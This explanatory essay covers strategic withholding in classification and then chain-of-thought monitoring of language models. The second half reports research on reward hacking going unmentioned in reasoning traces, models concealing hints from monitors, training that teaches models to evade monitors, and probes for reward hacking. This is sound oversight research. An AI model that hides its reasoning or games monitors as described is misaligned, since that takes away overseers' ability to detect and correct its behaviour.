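Krishnaswamy and colleagues developed three ways to find a truthful rule:

- MinCut treats every possible application as a point in a network. Accepting an application costs the share of people who submit it and should be rejected, and rejecting it costs the share who should be accepted. Rejecting an application while accepting a version of it with less information has an infinite cost. A standard algorithm then finds the cheapest way to divide the points. The result is optimal if the college knows how common each kind of application is, but with limited data it can overfit, and it can't judge applications unlike any it has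 seen.
- Hill-Climbing combines several simpler classifiers, each of which uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them. The college accepts an applicant if any of these classifiers does, so hiding a feature can only remove chances. Training updates each classifier in turn on the examples that all the others reject, until the total error stops falling.
- IC-LR is a version of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and accepts if the total is high enough. It gives features only values and weights of zero or more, and counts a missing feature as zero, so hiding one can never raise the total. If a feature such as debt counts against the applicant, the developer can include an inverted copy that is high when debt is low.

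They tested these methods on credit applications from four countries, balanced so that guessing would score 50%. To imitate unintentional gaps, they removed a random fifth of all values. They then measured accuracy when applicants reported everything they had and when each one withheld whatever would hurt their chances. The comparison methods either filled each gap with the average or most common value, or used a separate model for each set of available features.

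| Accuracy with four features | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-Climbing | 79.2% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| MinCut | 77.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% | 65.2% |
| IC-LR | 78.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Filling gaps, nothing hidden | 79.6% | 66.3% | 71.4% | 67.0% |
| Filling gaps, applicants hide features | 79.1% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Separate models, nothing hidden | 80.8% | 63.1% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
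| Separate models, applicants hide features | 54.5% | 50.8% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

The first three rows have one figure each because hiding features gains applicants nothing. Separate models did worst because applicants could choose among many classifiers, some trained on few examples. Filling in missing values worked well in Australia and Poland, where the filled-in values happened to count against the applicant, who therefore had little reason to hide anything.

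With all available features, sorted into categories, IC-LR's accuracy was between 65.3% and 80.5%. When nobody hid anything, filling in missing values was 0.4 to 3.0 points more accurate. When applicants hid features, the accuracy of filling in values fell to between 50.1% and 72.3%, at least 8 points below IC-LR. On these data, protection against withholding reduced overall accuracy only slightly. But the gaps not caused by hiding were random by design, whereas real applicants without a credit record may differ from the rest in ways that matter to a lender.

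### The cost to people with honest gaps

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which cases are wrongly rejected. In the example with 10,000 cases, suppose the signal always identifies a bad case when it is present. If a truthful rule rejects anyone because of the signal, it must also reject everyone whose signal is missing, including 495 good cases. If it accepted cases with a missing signal, all 100 bad ones could get through by withholding it. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare it to immigrants being unable to get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider it partly unavoidable, because if someone could get in without providing any information, everyone could.

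A decision-maker who doesn't have to accept or reject at once can set unclear cases aside. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) models this option and finds that decision-makers tend to abstain more when the people they judge act strategically. Other work, including *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), considers the risk of an audit. For example, a college could ask the testing companies whether an applicant has another score. This would distinguish applicants who have no other score from those who withheld one, but the checks would take effort.

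Keeping the rule secret to stop applicants from exploiting it can lead to more mistakes, as Shao (2025) shows in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* In Shao's model, the decision-maker keeps updating the classifier, and people who can't see the current version respond to a weighted average of past ones. This can multiply mistakes by 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old classifiers. At γ = 0.9, that is ten times as many. The model covers altered features in general, so it doesn't show how much secrecy would matter for withholding alone.

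### Treating silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about withholding. In its example, a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but can't lie. If the label promises "at least six", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. With buyers who reason this way, the seller does best to state the true number.

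The same reasoning applies to test scores. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a college treats an applicant who submits none as average, at 50. Everyone above 50 then submits. The silent applicants now average 25, so once the college adjusts its estimate, everyone above 25 submits too. This continues until only the lowest scorers have nothing to gain by submitting. Economists call this unravelling.

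Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesperson with several pieces of data about a product. The salesperson could always reveal everything, so any other report must leave the buyer's estimate of the product's quality at least as high as full disclosure would. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either. The salesperson therefore hides nothing that would change the buyer's estimate.

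This argument relies on the reader drawing the right conclusion when a subject withholds evidence, and on three conditions that often don't hold. Unlike a truthful classifier, it doesn't require the reader to commit to a rule in advance.

Unravelling is complete only if everyone has the evidence. Suppose a quarter of applicants never took the test and would have averaged 50. Unravelling then stops at a score of 33. The applicants who score below 33 also make up a quarter of the total and average about 17, so the silent group averages 33, and nobody below that gains by submitting. The college therefore underrates those who never took the test, at 33 instead of 50.

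Disclosure must also be free. If submitting a score is as bad for an applicant as losing 5 points, those below 10 stay silent, because submitting would leave them with less than 5, the silent group's average. Grossman notes that some facts, such as a doctor's skill, are too hard to explain or verify. Sellers can then offer a guarantee tied to something easy to check later, such as whether a car breaks down. Buyers should treat anything less than a full guarantee as bad news, just as they treat silence.

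Finally, the reader must know what could have been disclosed. Milgrom points out that the proof assumes a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and leaves open what happens when the buyer can't tell how much data the salesperson has. A college can't be suspicious that an applicant left out a test it has never heard of, and a monitor can't notice that a step of written reasoning is missing if nothing indicates that the step existed. Even when the buyer knows how much data there is, limited attention can prevent full disclosure. In Milgrom's second model, the buyer can take in only k pieces of data, so the salesperson reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those.

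### Forbidding inferences from silence

Real admissions have not unravelled into full disclosure. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) notes that fewer than half of early-decision applicants to US colleges in autumn 2022 reportedly submitted test scores. The gaps were not random. The paper cites evidence from the previous admissions cycle that students withheld low scores and considered each college's selectivity and stated policy.

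Dessein and colleagues explain why students withhold scores by assuming that the college commits to a rule. In their model, the college announces a stand-in score for applicants who submit none, and students submit only scores above it. The stand-in may depend on the rest of the applicant's file. The college doesn't lower it as better students submit, so unravelling never starts. The college may even prefer not to see the scores. If it wants to admit good fencers with low scores and expects public criticism, it can set their stand-in score so high that none of them submits, and nobody can point to an individual fencer's low score.

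Many colleges promise not to penalise applicants who leave out their test scores. Dessein and colleagues interpret this as a rule of "no adverse inference", under which the college replaces a missing score with the average score of all applicants with similar files, whether or not they submitted scores. In Rubin's terms, the college treats the scores as missing at random, although they are not. In their model, this rule helps some students with strong files and low scores, and harms some with middling files and middling scores.

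Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022), in *I Prefer Not To Say*, argue for a similar rule on grounds of privacy. They consider a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app. People who use such apps tend to be fitter, so a pricing model can infer poor fitness from a customer's refusal to share data. Without protection, the predictions for people who didn't share could be almost 20% worse than their basic details justified. With b for the basic details, z for the fitness data and Y for the customer's costs, their rule is:

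- if the customer withholds z, predict the average Y among all customers with the same b
- if the customer shares z, predict the average Y among sharers with the same b and z

They prove that no other rule predicts better without using the refusal as evidence, and that this rule is at least as accurate overall as one that ignores the fitness data.

If the basic details don't predict risk, this rule keeps the estimate in the earlier example at 1%, even though 7.5% of the people who withhold the signal are bad cases. A fraud investigator would call the 1% estimate an error, but the insurer's customers may be entitled to it. In this basic form, the rule also gives the least fit customers a reason to withhold their data, and the insurer or its other customers have to cover the difference.

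## Monitors that lose the written reasoning they rely on

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and it can leave out important information. An agent told to repair a program might write that it has found the bug, name the file it will edit and describe how it will check the result.

A monitor is a model or classifier that reads another system's reasoning traces, actions or both to flag harmful behaviour. If a monitor's primary evidence is the trace, and the trace is missing or uninformative, the monitor has to fall back on the system's actions and final answer.

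### Why monitors read the trace

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers have a chance to detect an intention to misbehave when AI systems reason in human language, although some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. An action alone often doesn't reveal the intention behind it. An agent that asks a user for full access to a computer may need it for the task or may plan to misuse it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a trace in which the model writes that it will lie to get this access, which makes its intention clear.

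According to the same paper, this works only if, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the trace contains the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. That condition fails if the model reasons in code, writes illegibly or doesn't write the step down. It also doesn't cover actions the model can plan without writing anything, since the trace can then be accurate but lack the plan.

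Some kinds of misbehaviour are easier than others to detect from a model's actions and answers without the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built two training tasks that illustrate the difference. In the first, a model earns a reward for writing a program that passes two tests the model can see. It can solve the problem properly or hard-code the two expected results. A third, hidden test can expose the hard-coding without the trace.

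In the second task, the model answers hard mathematics problems, and the grader accepts any negative number as well as the right answer. A monitor that can't solve the problem can't tell whether an answer of −7 is a solution or an exploit. A remark in the trace that negative numbers always pass would reveal the exploit.

### A limit on what the trace can add

Anwar and colleagues also worked out how much a trace can improve a monitor. Write X for the prompt, Z for the trace, O for the output and Y for the property to detect, such as whether the program cheats. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace with the best possible one that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, δ, obeys:

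0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

The quantity under the root contains conditional mutual information, which also describes what an instruction adds to a robot's camera image. Here it measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known, using natural logarithms. If the reduction is zero, the trace can't help any monitor.

Suppose an agent cheats on half of its tasks, and its trace correctly indicates whether it cheated 60% of the time. A monitor is right 50% of the time with only the prompt and 60% with the trace, so the gain in accuracy, δ, is 0.10. The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020, which gives a limit of √0.040, or 0.20, twice the actual gain. If the trace always revealed the truth, the gain would be 0.50 but the limit would be 1.18, which is larger than any possible gain in accuracy. The limit is therefore informative mainly when a trace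 reveals little.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when misbehaviour is rare, because a trace can share information with the property and still leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are harmful, and a suspicious phrase appears in 60 of the harmful runs and 140 of the harmless ones. Only 30% of the runs with the phrase are harmful, so the most accurate verdict is "harmless" for every run, with or without the trace, and δ is zero. Yet a run with the phrase is six times as likely to be harmful as a run without it. A developer who can review 200 runs by hand would find 60 harmful ones by choosing those with the phrase, and about 20 by choosing at random.

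The trace also has to be informative about the right thing. Anwar and colleagues split what it reveals about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part concerns the property, and the second concerns everything else about the output. A trace about variable names and the choice of algorithm might be enough to predict a program almost line by line but not to tell whether it cheats, so all of its information would belong to the second part.

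These formulas compare the trace with the prompt rather than with the output, which a monitor without the trace would normally fall back on. In Anwar and colleagues' framework, the property depends only on the prompt and the output, so the trace contains nothing more about it once the output is known. An ideal monitor reading the output would therefore do at least as well as an ideal one reading the trace. If a trace monitor does better in practice, either the output is hard to judge, as with −7, or the output doesn't determine the property, as with a motive. The trace also comes before the output, so a monitor reading it may be able to stop an action before it happens.

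Real monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap and elicitation error. The information gap is large when the monitor can't work out from the trace what the model will do, for instance because the reasoning is in code. Elicitation error occurs when the monitor has the output but still fails to recognise the property it is checking for, for example because a plausible excuse distracts it. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem at present, because current models are poor at hiding messages in ordinary text. A better monitor could reduce both errors but couldn't recover a step the model never wrote.

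### When monitors see only the answer

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) measured how well monitors did with different evidence. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times for each word, so it can compute more before it writes anything. The researchers tested Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, running them with the usual four loops and also with six and eight.

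The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. In five of the eight tasks, the hint was the right answer, presented as the user's guess. The monitor, another language model, judged whether the tested model had used the hint. Some prompts told the tested model not to mention the hint, and others warned it that a monitor would flag any mention.

A model may reach the right answer without using the hint, so the monitor shouldn't flag every right answer. The researchers estimated the share that it should flag at a minimum:

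R = (success rate with the hint − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the hint

monitorability = share of successful hinted runs that the monitor flags ÷ R, up to a maximum of 1

They ran every question four times. If a model succeeds in all four runs with the hint and in one of four without it, R is 0.75. A monitor that flags two of the four hinted runs scores 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 0.67.

| Ouro-1.4B, told to conceal the hint; monitor reads the trace | 4 loops | 8 loops |
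|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores fell on these three tasks and stayed fairly stable on the other five. The logic figures are uncertain because they come from at most 50 questions. The models solved most tasks about as well with more loops, and changes in their success rates did not track changes in monitorability. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Extra internal computation can therefore apparently make concealment more effective on some tasks, but a looped design alone doesn't make a model hard to monitor.

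In three of the eight tasks, the hint was instead an extra condition for the model to take into account. On these tasks, more loops left the trace about as revealing as before, but monitorability from the model's actions fell significantly. (The paper's methods section describes the action-only monitor as also receiving the trace, which is probably an error.) On the tasks where the hint is the right answer, the final answer can reveal little because it looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied the user's guess.

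Actions reveal more about some other kinds of misbehaviour. If an agent deletes a database, its action log records the deletion whatever its trace contains. Losing the trace matters most when a monitor needs it to establish why a system did something, or whether it relied on a source it shouldn't have used. The monitor still returns a verdict in these cases.

### How reasoning disappears without a plan to hide it

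A model's trace can become less useful even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. One example comes from a passage on reward hacking in the safety card of Google's model Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that the developers didn't intend, such as by exploiting a faulty grader. To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing training run that had applied such pressure. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

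During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting hacking words in the traces would have concluded that hacking was declining. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, these words stayed about as frequent throughout, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

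Anwar and colleagues report that models sometimes came to obscure their reasoning even when training put no pressure on the trace, which can make the trace less useful to a monitor.

Better pretraining can have a similar effect by making written steps less necessary. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity before further training, meaning they predicted text better, were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. It also found that some changes in architecture improved this ability.

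OpenAI's second measure was how well a model can control what appears in its trace when asked. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions, and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. A model needs the same ability to follow Wang and colleagues' prompts to conceal a hint.

Both measures concern what a model can do, and OpenAI calls them imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may write out its steps even when it could solve the problem silently, and it may have no reason to censor its trace even if it could. Perplexity also falls as developers improve their models in other ways, so a correlation alone doesn't show how much a fall in perplexity would weaken a monitor. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers more evidence for the link and asks all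 the leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

Newer models don't always have more control over their reasoning traces. According to Cheng, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control in October 2026 than any current model, and nobody had noticed this at its release because the test didn't yet exist. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, some faster than expected.

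### Treating a missing trace as a warning

A monitor could treat a missing or empty trace as suspicious when the model chooses what to withhold. But the gap is weaker evidence of harm the more often harmless runs have it too. If models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, so that 60% of harmless runs and 80% of harmful ones lack relevant written reasoning, a gap multiplies the odds of harm by only about 1.3. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, it multiplied them by eight.

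The warning is more useful on tasks that a model can't do without writing. A developer can test for this by stopping the model from writing a trace and recording which tasks it still completes. If it later completes a much harder task after writing only two vague sentences, it must have reasoned outside the trace or found a shortcut. This inference works for fewer tasks as models get better at reasoning without writing.

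A long trace can also have little to do with the output. Anwar and colleagues use a quantity in training that could help to detect this. For one prompt, they have the model write 16 traces and calculate:

score = log P(output | its own trace) − log (average of P(output | trace) over the 16 traces)

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average, the score is the logarithm of 4, about 1.4. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the score is zero, and its own trace did nothing to determine the output. But that also happens on easy questions, where every trace leads to the same right answer. A low score would therefore be a reason to look closer only where the traces should matter. Calculating the score requires access to the model's probabilities.

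### Training models to write informative traces

Anwar and colleagues added this score to the reward. In the mathematics task, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to satisfy both the faulty grader and a monitor that checked its trace for cheating. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine but give answers that exploited the grader. With the extra reward, it exploited the grader less and its traces were more open. The extra reward requires no examples labelled as harmful and doesn't train the model against a particular monitor.

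In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) summarise a separate paper in which they and two colleagues used the same kind of reward to repair the traces of three models. One model's traces had become less useful because training had compressed them, another's because the model had learned to evade a monitor, and the third's because of fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitors did better on all three after the extra training.

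The researchers themselves caused the damage in these models, so the results don't show that the method would restore reasoning that a much stronger model no longer needs to write. The reward also covers everything in the output, including parts unrelated to harm, so a model could raise its score by describing the program in more detail or by copying the answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues did not see copying, and found that monitors generally improved as the score rose, but the formula doesn't guarantee this improvement for any particular kind of misbehaviour.

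### Reading internal activity as a second signal

A developer can also look for evidence inside the network. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal during reward hacking and probes that detect it while the model is running. These probes don't need the model to write anything about the hack. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an outside test would be valuable.

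*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text, whereas probes look for a property that someone has chosen in advance. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first describes a set of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to retain information about the activations.

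During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested in cases where it had not said so. The second signal therefore added information that the trace lacked. However, the training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so a description may include wrong or misleading details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods for this reason.

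In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team is giving more attention to monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. The team expects outputs and written reasoning to become less informative, and found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors.

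Such a monitor adds most to a trace monitor if the two miss different cases. Suppose the trace monitor misses 30% of harmful runs and a probe misses 40%. If their misses are independent, only 12% of harmful runs go undetected by both. If the probe misses every run that the trace monitor misses, 30% still go undetected. False alarms also add up, so if each monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, together they may flag up to 4%.

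The two signals are unlikely to be fully independent, since Bakker and Anwar found that rewarding informative traces also made probes better at predicting unsafe responses. The combination therefore needs testing on harmful runs whose traces don't mention the harm, because tests on openly discussed hacks would mostly cover cases the trace monitor already catches.

In Google's training run, pressure on the written reasoning removed much of the talk about hacking but left the hacking in place. Penalising a model whenever a probe of its internal activity detects hacking could similarly teach it to hack in ways the probe doesn't register, and the developer would then lose the second signal as well.
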